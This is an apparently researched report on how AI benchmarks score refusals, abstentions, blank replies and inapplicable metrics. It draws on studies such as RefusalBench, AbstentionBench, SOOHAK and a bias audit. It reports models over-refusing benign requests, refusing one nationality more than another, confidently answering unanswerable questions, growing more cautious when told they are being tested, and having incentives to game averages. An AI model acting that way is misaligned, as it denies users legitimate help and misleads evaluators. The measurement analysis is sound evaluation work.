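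There are good reasons not to count evasion as lying. A lie requires a false statement, and Ren and colleagues deliberately excluded cases where a model deceives by withholding information. Some of their prompts also ask for disinformation, which an honest writer would refuse to produce. But when someone asks for a plain fact, evasion leaves them without an answer, so a single rule for evasion doesn't suit every prompt. Ren and colleagues publish the shares of both honest answers and lies, so readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

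### Why TruthfulQA added a second measure

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They counted an answer as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false, and noted that a model that answered "No comment" every time would therefore count as perfectly truthful.

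TruthfulQA counts a refusal as truthful, so it also measures whether each answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raised. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. Nearly two thirds of its truthful answers were therefore uninformative. The human participant scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

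Changing GPT-3's prompt had a large effect on the share of answers that were true, but not on the share that were both true and informative. A prompt that made the model more truthful mostly replaced false answers with uninformative ones, so a developer who looked only at truthfulness would have wrongly thought the model had become more useful.

### Few errors and few answers

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions on its two hallucination tests, SimpleQA and a test that asked for facts about real people. The models could not search the web in either test.

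On the test about people, both Claude models had extremely low hallucination rates, but OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers. On SimpleQA, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so the Claude models made fewer errors largely because they attempted fewer questions.

Suppose one model attempts 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 wrong, while another attempts all 100 and gets 50 wrong. An evaluator who counts only errors would report error rates of 15% and 50%. But half of the answers each model gives are wrong, and the first model gives 35 fewer right answers.

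Equal ratios don't prove that the Claude models abstained at random. These models may have been able to answer fewer questions correctly than o3, and may have declined many that they would have got wrong. To find out, an evaluator would have to make them answer the questions they declined. Even after declining 81% of the music questions, Sonnet 4 got only 25% of the rest right.

OpenAI's "refused" grade also covers both abstentions and refusals. Sonnet 4, for example, declined on privacy grounds to say where a well-known Indian YouTuber got married. These models are several generations old, and OpenAI notes that models do extremely well on such questions when they can browse the web.

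### A bias audit with the refusals left out

*Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) argues that question-and-answer fairness tests often treat a refusal as a sign of fairness.

A model can also treat two groups differently by refusing to answer questions about one of them more often. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested whether common bias-scoring tools detect this in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. They asked three small open models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) about people described as American or North Korean, with various mental health conditions. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting the person a room. The other asked what action to take in matters such as housing assistance. Each set had 60 prompts in two wordings, for a total of 360 responses across the three models.

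Bias audits often discard refusals before scoring, on the reasonable grounds that a two-word non-answer contains nothing to assess. Kashif and colleagues applied such a filter and found 154 refusals, all from Llama 3.1.

| Prompts | Llama 3.1 refused, North Korean | Llama 3.1 refused, American | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 (1.52 to 3.31) |
| Actions | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 (1.51 to 2.07) |

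(The second ratio would have been only 1.15 if the filter had missed refusals typed with a curly apostrophe, as its original version did.)

They then scored the responses with seven instruments: two word lists, a classifier trained to detect toxic comments, and four language models acting as judges. They did this first without the refusals and then with them.

Dropping the refusals removes the gap in refusals between nationalities from the data. For the action prompts, it leaves 27 of Llama 3.1's replies about Americans and 2 about North Koreans. The instruments can compare the wording of those 29 replies, but the 91 dropped refusals don't affect the result.

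Putting the refusals back lowered most of the ratios, so it did not solve this problem. Each ratio in the table is the score or flag rate for North Korean prompts divided by the one for American prompts, so a figure above 1 indicates more bias in replies about North Koreans.

| Instrument | Feelings: refusals dropped → included | Actions: refusals dropped → included |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 → 1.95 | 0.98 → 0.81 |
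| HurtLex (word list) | 0.79 → 1.18 | 0.92 → 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 2.38 → 2.03 | 6.19 → 4.88 |
| Mistral as judge | 4.96 → 3.78 | Undefined; it flagged nothing |

The coverage identity explains the falls. When refusals are included, a model that refuses more prompts about a group looks less biased towards that group. The three models together answered 137 of 180 feelings prompts about North Koreans and 160 of 180 about Americans. If an instrument never flags a refusal, including refusals multiplies the ratio between the groups by 137 ÷ 160, or 0.86. For the Llama judge, this predicts a fall from 2.38 to 2.04, and the observed ratio was 2.03. The match is partly luck, because the judge did flag a few refusals.

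HurtLex moved in the other direction because it mistakenly counts "I can't" as hurtful. The software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the list of hurtful words. Without that entry, the ratios with refusals included are 0.77 and 0.97. Of the other three instruments, the toxicity classifier flagged no refusals, and two Gemma judges flagged most replies of every kind, so their ratios stayed near 1.

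A better judge wouldn't solve the problem if it still evaluated one reply at a time. The Llama judge flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, and in 10 of those its explanation identified the refusal itself as a harm. But its explanations also identified refusals of American prompts as harms, because it couldn't compare the two groups.

Kashif and colleagues therefore propose a two-channel audit, with one channel for each group's refusal rate and another for bias in the content of completed replies. For Llama 3.1 on the action prompts, the first channel would show refusal rates of 97% and 55%. The second would compare 2 replies with 27, which is too few to support any conclusion, so an auditor should print the number of completed replies next to the second result. Kashif and colleagues also want a third category for replies that open with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer. In the feelings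 set, 28 of the 160 answers about Americans did this, compared with 8 of the 137 about North Koreans.

The study shows that standard scoring can hide a large gap in refusals, but not how common such gaps are. Only one of the three small models refused anything. That model may have reacted to sanctions on North Korea rather than to nationality itself. Half of the action prompts also asked about declining to help, and refusing to answer one of those isn't obviously worse for the person concerned. These limitations don't weaken the case for the first channel, which takes almost no effort to report.

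### RefusalBench and unwarranted refusals

On a safety test, refusing a harmful request is a success, so scoring every refusal as zero would be wrong. But a high refusal rate doesn't show that a model refuses the right things. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group set much the same task for a benign, a borderline and a "dual-use" target (one with both peaceful and dangerous uses). In one group, the task is to design a protein that binds to a human receptor, a tuberculosis protein or a bacterial toxin.

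On identical prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Neither result is good, because Llama refused almost nothing and Kimi refused 91.5% of the benign prompts.

Weidener and colleagues weigh warranted refusals against unwarranted ones using Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign prompts. A perfect score is 1. A model that refuses every prompt or none scores 0.

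The project also includes 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Its public leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, calculates J from these prompts instead of the dual-use ones. The two versions of J can differ greatly.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Clearly harmful refused | J, dual-use version | J, clearly harmful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
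| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Grok 4.20 has the best J on both versions, although six models refused more often. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, the overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%. Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so nearly all the additional refusals were of benign requests, but a test that only rewards refusals would count them as progress. Applied Scientific Intelligence reports a J of 0.43 for the later Opus 4.8, though two of the three models that judged its replies were new.

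Gemini 3.1 Pro shows how much depends on which refusals count as warranted. It helped with most of the dual-use prompts but refused nearly all of the clearly harmful ones. Weidener and colleagues say that the dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context, and a protein that binds to a toxin could become an antidote. The leaderboard's version therefore has the better claim to measure warranted refusals, though it relies on only 15 prompts. (GPT-5.4 Mini's results are odd, because it refused the clearly harmful prompts less often than the dual-use ones. Different graders scored the two sets, which may explain part of this.)

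J also falls by the same amount whether a model refuses another percentage point of benign requests or answers another percentage point of harmful ones. A biosecurity official might reasonably object to that equal weighting. Weidener and colleagues publish both refusal rates, which lets readers choose their own weights.

As with Fable 5's blocked questions, these figures reflect the whole service, not just the model. Safety policy was the stated reason for 99.8% of the Anthropic models' refusals on the main prompts. Weidener and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a policy filter rather than case-by-case reasoning by the model.

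### Averages over several safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined whether safety benchmarks measure the same thing. It used responses from up to 192 models to estimate each model's ability on each of eight benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and the other two cover truthfulness and harm in health-related contexts.

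They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that explain the correlations between scores. One trait explained 47% of the variation among the 134 models with complete data, and three traits explained 77%. The researchers call the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones too. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly models refused.

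Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model can raise its average safety score by indiscriminately refusing more requests. A model that refused everything would presumably score 100% on the five refusal benchmarks, so it would average 62.5% across all eight even if it scored zero on the other three.

In another of their experiments, they raised models' scores by telling them that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When this instruction applied to every request, the models' estimated ability on part of HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 on the statistical model's scale. For an item of average discrimination (1) that a model used to pass half the time, this would raise the pass rate to about 84%. HarmBench contains no harmless requests, so the result doesn't show how the extra caution would affect answers to them.

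Even one refusal benchmark may combine several traits. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a widely used collection. Models passed an average of 92% to 94% of the items in three of the sets, so those scores do little to distinguish models. Only the HarmBench scores, which averaged 67%, varied enough for detailed analysis.

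Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models to the results of 81 language models on 398 HarmBench items, then tested them on results held back from the fitting. A version with three traits predicted these results clearly better than the best version with one (an error of 0.258 against 0.322). The three traits correspond to direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, which make up a quarter of the items. Two language models can therefore have the same HarmBench score even though one readily reproduces copyrighted text and the other more often helps with dangerous requests.

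These traits are statistical summaries, and a different selection of models or items could produce different ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues can't firmly decide whether there are two traits or three. The negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard doesn't depend on the number of traits, and it is enough to make a single average misleading.

### What a test needs before it credits a refusal

Before crediting a refusal, an evaluator needs a good reason to think it was right. In one of the tests from the 2025 exercise, a hidden instruction tells the model never to reveal a password, and a user then tries to extract it. Refusing is correct under that instruction, so OpenAI could fairly give Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 perfect scores for keeping the secret. Without such a rule, the evaluator has to establish in some other way that the request is harmful. Weidener and colleagues required each of their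 15 clearly harmful prompts to concern a high-risk agent, state a harmful aim, ask for practical steps and give no defensive or medical purpose. Each prompt also had to be specific enough for independent reviewers to agree that a model should refuse it.

The test also needs harmless requests on which a refusal counts against the model, and it must treat blank replies the same way in both sets. RefusalBench includes harmless requests but treats blank replies inconsistently. On the clearly harmful prompts, an empty reply counts as a refusal. On the benign prompts, the leaderboard counts only direct and indirect refusals, and a reply that is blank for reasons other than safety goes in a separate "non-responsive" category. If these rules were applied literally, a model that returned nothing would have a refusal rate of 100% on harmful prompts and 0% on benign ones, giving it a perfect J of 1.

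No tested model is likely to have gained much from this, because only 1.3% of replies to the main prompts were non-responsive. Counting blank replies as refusals in both sets would give the silent model a J of 0. Recording them as unmeasured would leave it without a score, which is more accurate if a service error caused the blank replies.

Finally, the grader has to read what the model wrote. In one password test, o3 kept the secret but failed to follow its instructions, because it gave a standard refusal instead of saying "No way...". Half of the 18 frontier models in RefusalBench showed a pattern of helping with dual-use prompts while adding caveats or leaving parts out. A simple refusal rate counts such a reply as full compliance, even if the model left out the dangerous part.

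## How should questions with no valid answer, or outside a test's scope, be scored?

A dog owner writes that the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The dose can't be calculated without the weight, so a good reply asks for it. A test that awards points only for doses would mark that reply wrong.

Suppose an airline's booking assistant gets the same question with the animal's weight included. The question now has a correct answer, and the model behind the assistant may be able to give it, but the airline doesn't want its software to give dosing advice for animals. Declining is again the right response, and a correct dose could count as a failure.

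Some measures also don't apply to every output. If a program rates the sharpness of the images on a web page, no score is valid for a page without images, even though the model may have done exactly what the user asked.

### AbstentionBench and later tests

The example of the dog's missing weight comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some have no known answer. Others rest on a false premise, lack essential context, have an unclear intent, ask for an opinion or concern events too recent for the model's training data. The collection also includes answerable questions. Any reply that avoids a definite answer counts as an abstention, including one that asks for clarification or corrects the premise.

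The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Precision is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. If a model gets 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions and abstains on 60 unanswerable ones and 10 answerable ones, its recall is 60% and its precision is 60 ÷ 70, or about 86%. If it abstained on all 200, its recall would be 100% and its precision 50%. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because the models they tested rarely abstained needlessly.

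None of the 20 models abstained reliably. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with famously unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set, and larger Llama models did no better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions they were built from, even on mathematics. Their reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

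These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the 24% figure is based on only two of them. Later work on small open models had similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the versions without reasoning training were better at abstaining. The reasoning models typically found the gap in the question within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning. A training reward that penalizes reasoning past that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

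*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 21 models using a set of more than 60,000 terms for things that don't exist. Even frontier models failed to abstain, especially when the question assumed the thing was real. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that models almost never abstained on questions about images and documents when given ordinary prompts. With one reasoning-based method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 82.8% of the unanswerable document questions correctly but only 46.4% of the answerable ones, a difference that a single average would hide.

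Training can make a model abstain more often. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut a small model's error rate on a mathematics contest from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by 3.1 points. But every problem in that contest has an answer, so the result doesn't show whether the model would detect a flawed one.

### SOOHAK: credit for naming the flaw

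Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soohak*, test that directly. Their mathematics benchmark has 340 problems at graduate or research level and 99 flawed ones, which contain a contradiction, lack an assumption or have no unique answer. The flaws are realistic, because mathematicians and students submitted these problems for the benchmark and reviewers then rejected them. A model gets credit only if it diagnoses the flaw, so neither "I don't know" nor an empty reply earns anything. (Son and colleagues call this the refusal subset, although safety policy plays no part in it.)

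No model reached 50%. GLM-5, an open model, came closest with 49.5%, averaged over three attempts per problem. GPT-5 scored 43.1%, Claude Opus 4.5 26.6% and Qwen3-235B 2.7%. Newer models have since scored higher than all of these, so one may already have passed 50%.

GLM-5 diagnosed the flaw at least once on 73 of the 99 problems, but on those 73 it succeeded in only about two of every three attempts. If one success in three attempts were enough to count a problem as solved, six of the 11 models would score above 50%.

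Noticing that a problem is flawed is a different skill from solving a sound one. GLM-5 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on the flawed problems but solved only 9.6% of the 340 sound ones, compared with 30.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. More computing power steadily raised scores on the sound problems but not on the flawed ones.

Under the strict rule, admitting to being stuck scores zero, the same as confidently stating a false result, though most mathematicians would much prefer the admission. An evaluator who keeps SOOHAK's standard could also report the share of flawed problems on which the model gave a definite answer.

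### The same question with and without its answer

A model can also learn to spot unanswerable questions by their wording. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) covers questions that a robot has to answer from what it sees. In its tests, simple classifiers that read only the question's text matched models fine-tuned with the images. Some of AbstentionBench's mathematics questions may give similar clues, because Kirichenko and colleagues made them unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

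*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping each question's wording fixed. It uses 194 multiple-choice questions based on findings in Arctic research. Each question has two versions, both with the option "I abstain from answering". One version has the correct answer and three wrong ones. The other replaces the correct answer with a fourth wrong one, so abstaining is the only right choice.

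Eight models answered each version three times. In this table, "needless abstention" is the share of replies that abstained even though a correct option was available, and "false commitment" is the share that chose an option even though none was correct. Overall accuracy counts correct answers when a correct option was available and abstentions when there was none.

| Model | Needless abstention | False commitment | Rise in abstention when the answer is removed | Overall accuracy |
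|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 25.9% | 11.1 points | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 49.0% | 2.5 points | 40.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 52.5% | 6.2 points | 43.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 53.1% | 10.8 points | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 89.7% | 3.9 points | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 91.4% | 2.6 points | 32.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 97.9% | 1.9 points | 29.8% |
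| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 98.5% | 1.5 points | 26.6% |

Removing the correct answer barely changed what most models did. Only the rises for Astra and Fable 5.1 are statistically significant after correcting for testing eight models. The figures imply that Sol chose the correct option about 58% of the time when it was available. When it wasn't, Sol abstained only 2% of the time, so on more than half the questions it went from the right answer to a wrong one. It seems to have picked the best option listed without evaluating whether any of them was true.

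The combined scores are misleading here. A model that abstained every time would have an overall accuracy of 50%, ahead of seven of the eight models. Its abstention F1-score, which combines precision and recall, would be 0.667, ahead of even the best real model at 0.618. The rise in abstention is harder to game because it is again Youden's J, which is 0 for a model that always or never abstains.

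Astra's results also weaken AbstentionBench's reason for focusing on recall. The correct answer was missing in only 54% of the cases where Astra abstained, compared with 50% if it had abstained every time.

"Needless" is too harsh a word for some of these abstentions. The models had to answer without the research papers, and a model that doesn't know an Arctic finding is right to say so whenever the scoring penalizes errors. When the correct option was available, Astra was right on roughly 92% of the questions it answered, compared with about 70% for Fable 5.1, so Astra was evidently abstaining with some judgement. Also, no Arctic scientist checked the questions, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong.

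### Why an empty reply must not pass

A blank reply can score well on questions with no valid answer, as it can on some safety tests, when the grader checks only for invented answers. *HalluLens* (2025), for example, asks about made-up names and measures how often a model accepts them as real, and a model that gives a blank reply has not accepted the name.

*Score Calculation*, from the German infection research centre HZI, describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented Latin species names. For each reply, a model earns 3 points for refusing or returning "NA", 2 for claiming limited knowledge of the species, 1 for intermediate and 0 for extensive. The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge for at most 0.5% of the names, and the worst for about 65%.

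The scale distinguishes degrees of invention, but full marks are too easy to get. Every species is fictitious, so declining to answer never loses points. A biology filter as broad as the one Fable 5 launched with could have blocked all 200 questions and given the model a perfect 3. Much statistical software also writes "NA" for a missing value, so a careless script could give a failed request the same 3 points. Adding real species would lower the score of a model that refuses everything, and accepting "NA" only when the model itself wrote it would stop failed requests from earning points. The 2 points for limited knowledge are also generous, since a model that reported limited knowledge of every fictitious species would still get two thirds of the maximum.

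GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI, lets a grader tell a correct answer of "nothing" from a missing reply. The model reads a long list of arrows between the nodes of a network, and one task is to name every node with an arrow pointing to a given node. *Trace as State* (Zou and Tang, 2026) used 100 problems of this kind. In 13 of them no such node exists, so the correct answer is an empty set, which the model must write as "[]" after the words "Final Answer:".

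Their scorer gives that reply full marks on those 13 problems and gives zero to a missing or malformed reply on any problem. The full marks need a special rule because F1, the usual measure of overlap between two sets, is undefined when both sets are empty. F1 is twice the number of shared nodes divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes, so two empty sets give zero divided by zero.

If the scorer had treated a blank reply as an empty set, a model that returned nothing would have scored 13%. A model that wrote "[]" every time would still score 13%. That is a high baseline for a task on which DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview got 29.2% of the sets exactly right on its first pass, so it would help to report separately the 13 problems whose correct answer is an empty set.

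Each of the stricter tests gives credit only when the model shows some positive sign. In SOOHAK the model must name a flaw, in GraphWalks it must write a well-formed empty set, and in the Arctic test it must select the abstention option. Wilcox and colleagues exclude invalid replies from the calculation.

### Questions outside a system's scope

Every definite answer to a question with no valid answer is wrong. A true answer may still be unwanted if the question falls outside the system's job, so the evaluator has to write down what that job is before the test.

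In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues treat a question about recent events from the FreshQA dataset as unanswerable if the correct answer has changed since the models' training data ended. But a newer model may have learned the new answer, and a model with web search can look it up. Abstaining would be a mistake for those models, so anyone who reuses the dataset has to relabel it for each system.

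On these questions, the more accurate models tended to abstain less. An average score over both kinds of question could therefore rise even as models got worse at recognising when their knowledge was out of date.

A system may also lack the means to handle a request. *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models build web pages from 1,572 requests by real users, 123 of which came with images. Some of the models tested read only text. Scoring them zero on those 123 requests would have penalized them for something other than page building, and leaving the requests out would have given them a different test. Liu and colleagues instead gave them descriptions of the images written by another model. This keeps the test the same size for every model, but the text-only models' scores depend partly on the model that wrote the descriptions, much as a fallback score depends on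 the second model. A buyer who needs a model that can read images should count those requests as failures for the text-only models.

An evaluator could adapt the Arctic design to fairly test a product with a narrow job. For the airline's assistant, the evaluator could pair the dosage question with one about taking a dog on board, and report how often the assistant declines each.

### Web pages without images

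WebCoderBench scores each page from 0 to 100 on 24 metrics, some of which divide by a count of things on the page. Media Quality, for example, involves the number of faulty images and videos divided by the total number, so a page with no images or videos gives zero divided by zero. Most pages had neither. Only 147 of GLM-4.5's 1,572 pages got a Media Quality score, and only 20 of Qwen3-Coder-Plus's pages did.

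Liu and colleagues leave pages without images out of the average, mainly because they convert each score to a z-score before combining metrics. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a score differs from the average. If 2% of pages have images and each of those scores 80, while the rest count as 0, the average is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 11.2. A page with images is then 7 standard deviations above average, and the metric depends almost entirely on whether a page has images rather than on their quality.

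A zero would also be unfair when a user asked for a countdown timer that needs no pictures, but full marks would be no better. The published formula for a related metric, which checks for badly used placeholder images, adds 1 to the number of images before dividing, so taken literally it gives a page without images a perfect 100.

On some metrics, the number of unscorable pages differs greatly between models, although Liu and colleagues give the lack of a large difference as another reason to exclude those pages. On Layout Consistency, which checks whether the elements of a page line up, GLM-4.5 had 505 pages with no score and GPT-4o had 1,236. GPT-4o came last of the 14 systems overall but second on Layout Consistency. It also did badly on a metric that penalizes large blank areas, so its pages probably had fewer elements to misalign.

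That is the pattern to expect if exclusion rewards a model for leaving things out, although one metric can't establish the cause. Media Quality shows the opposite pattern. GLM-4.5 had both the most scorable pages of the 12 language models and the highest score.

Models have an incentive to leave the images off their weaker pages, whether or not any model has done so, because this would raise their average. Similarly, a model can raise an average that counts only valid answers by refusing questions it would get wrong.

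Some of the excluded pages had worse problems than a lack of images. Liu and colleagues describe pages that never finished loading or closed immediately, and pages so full of one repeated character that the language model judging them couldn't follow its instructions. These problems are at least partly faults in the pages, so excluding those pages removes some of a model's worst work from its average. They also list timeouts in an outside testing tool, which are a better reason to treat a page as unmeasured.

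### Deciding what applies before seeing the output

An evaluator can remove the incentive by deciding which metrics apply before any model runs, based only on the request. WebCoderBench apparently does this for Visual Alignment, which compares each page with a checklist of the user's visual requirements. The metric excludes between 485 and 487 requests for each of the 12 language models, presumably because almost all of those requests include no visual requirements.

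The same approach could work for images. In 28 of the 123 requests that came with images, the user asked for them to appear on the finished page. If the page omits them, the model has failed and should score zero.

To see what the rule would change, take ten requests, six of which call for images, and three imaginary models.

| Model | Images on the six pages that need them | Images on the other four pages | Score if pages without images drop out | Score if the request decides |
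|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On all six, averaging 70 | None | 70 | 70 |
| B | On two, averaging 90 | None | 90 | 30 |
| C | On all six, averaging 70 | One, broken (0) | 60 | 70 |

Model B ranks first when skipped pages are excluded from the score, because it skipped four of the six pages that needed images, but it ranks last when the request determines which pages count. Scoring by the request also leaves out model C's mistake, because nobody asked for the image that C broke. A user would still see the broken image, so the evaluator should count faults in unrequested extras and publish that number next to the score.

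The rule also requires someone to judge what each request needs. This is easy for a timer, but a one-line request for a bakery's home page could reasonably produce a page with or without photographs. WebCoderBench has 78 requests that its labellers called vague. For requests like these, it is probably safest to treat images as optional and leave the metric out for every model. Some of those decisions will be wrong, but no model can improve its score by leaving things off the page.

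## Which result formats keep more than right and wrong?

If an evaluator decides in advance that a question doesn't apply to a product, the results file needs a way to record that decision. A file that contains only ones and zeros can't record it, or a refusal, a timeout or an unreadable reply.

When Epoch AI scores GPQA Diamond, it gives no points for an answer that lacks the required form, such as "Answer: C". In one old result, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing. If its readable answers were at least as good as guesses, at most 60% of its replies were readable, because 60% of 25% is 15%. A separate mark for unreadable replies would let readers count them directly instead of estimating this limit from the score.

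One remedy is to give failures a middle score. *SSA-COMET* (2025), a paper on rating machine translations for African languages, uses language models to score translations from 0 to 1 and counts an uninterpretable reply as a neutral 0.5. The paper argues that discarding such replies could bias the sample, hide a model's weaknesses and make systems harder to compare. But 0.5 is neutral only if ordinary scores average about 0.5. If they average 0.8, each failure scores 0.3 below average. Nobody can later tell a failure from a real 0.5, either. These problems do little harm when failures are rare, as they were in that study.

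### Empty cells

Databases have long had a better option, the null, which marks a cell as having no value. In SQL, the standard database language, the built-in average skips nulls, so 1, 0, null and 1 average 0.67, not the 0.5 they would average if the null counted as 0. Scientific software often uses NaN ("not a number") for the same purpose, but any ordinary sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so the averaging code has to skip it explicitly.

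The Stanford AIMS Lab, which studies AI measurement, stores evaluation results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Each cell holds a score, or NaN if nobody evaluated that model on that item. The lab's *Measurement Data Bank* has 92.1 million responses from 270 benchmarks in this format.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *ReEval* table covers 183 models and 84,327 items, and marks each cell as correct, incorrect or unobserved. Only 37% of the cells are observed, so about 9.7 million of the 15.4 million are empty. Scoring the empty cells as zero would be misleading, because a model with typical coverage that got 80% of its observed items right would drop to about 30%.

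An empty cell doesn't show why the result is missing, though, and "incorrect" may cover more than wrong answers. ReEval lists one release of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro twice. The entry labelled as having no safety blocks ranks first with 87%, and the ordinary one ranks 11th with 80%. Most cells are empty, so evaluators may well have run the two versions on different items. The ordinary version's blocked replies may also count as incorrect. Readers can't tell which explanation is right when cells are only marked correct, incorrect or left empty.

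### Verdicts in conformance testing

Conformance testing checks whether a product, such as a phone, follows a technical standard. The *Glossary* of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, defines three verdicts. A pass means the test gave evidence of conformance, a fail means it showed an invalid event or a breach of at least one requirement, and inconclusive means the tester can give neither a pass nor a fail.

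ETSI also maintains TTCN-3, a programming language for writing these tests. Its standard, ETSI (2021), has two further verdicts, "none", which is the starting value, and "error", which marks a fault that occurs while the test is running. (ETSI's *TTCN-3 standards* lists a 2024 edition as the latest.) Test authors can assign the other four verdicts, but only the test system can set "error", and no other verdict can replace it. A test that overruns a time limit set for the whole test also gets "error" rather than "fail".

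A test can have several parts that run at once, each with its own verdict. When the system combines them, fail overrides inconclusive, which overrides pass, which overrides none. Two passes and one inconclusive verdict therefore give an inconclusive result, whereas an average that skipped the inconclusive verdict as a missing value would give full marks.

A record consists of a verdict and an optional text giving the reason, such as pass with "Value received: 5". The reason does not affect the verdict, and it is easy to lose because replacing the verdict without giving a new reason clears the old text. The verdicts have no numerical values, so a laboratory can count them but not average them.

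TTCN-3 has no verdict for a test that doesn't apply. ETSI's glossary describes a checklist of the capabilities a product supports, which laboratories can use to select tests before running any. Using a user's request to decide which metrics apply to a web page is the same safeguard.

### EARL's five outcomes

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) created the vocabulary in *Evaluation and Report Language (EARL) 1.0 Schema* mainly so that web accessibility checking tools could exchange results. The vocabulary defines five outcomes, shown here with the closest match in TTCN-3.

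| EARL outcome | W3C's meaning | Closest TTCN-3 verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | The subject passed the test | Pass |
| Failed | The subject failed the test | Fail |
| Cannot tell | It is unclear whether the subject passed or failed | Inconclusive |
| Inapplicable | The test does not apply to the subject | No equivalent |
| Untested | Nobody has carried out the test | None |

An EARL record also names who or what ran the test, what they tested and which requirement they tested it against. In one of W3C's examples, a program checks a page's code, the outcome is "failed", and a note gives the line with the unclosed element. EARL does not define an average, so anyone who wants a pass rate has to choose which outcomes to count. A page without images would be "inapplicable" on a test of image quality and would not need a score of 0 or 100.

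Users can define their own outcomes as subtypes of the standard ones. In W3C's example, a "warning" is a subtype of pass, so software with no special rule for warnings can still count it as a pass. An AI evaluator could similarly add "blocked by a filter" as a subtype of "cannot tell".

EARL has no code for a crash. Carroll (2007), who used a draft of EARL to report tests of software that sometimes crashed, pointed this out and suggested the name "disaster". TTCN-3's "error" wouldn't quite fit, because it marks a fault in running the test, while Carroll's crashes were in the software under test. Such crashes should normally count against the software.

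EARL never became a full W3C standard. The group's charter ended before enough software used the vocabulary, and W3C published it as a note instead.

### AusClinBench's declined answers

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidizes. The models fill in a form that includes an explicit way to decline, and software compares each field with the answer key. Each answer counts as correct, declined or a confident error, which is a wrong answer with no decline.

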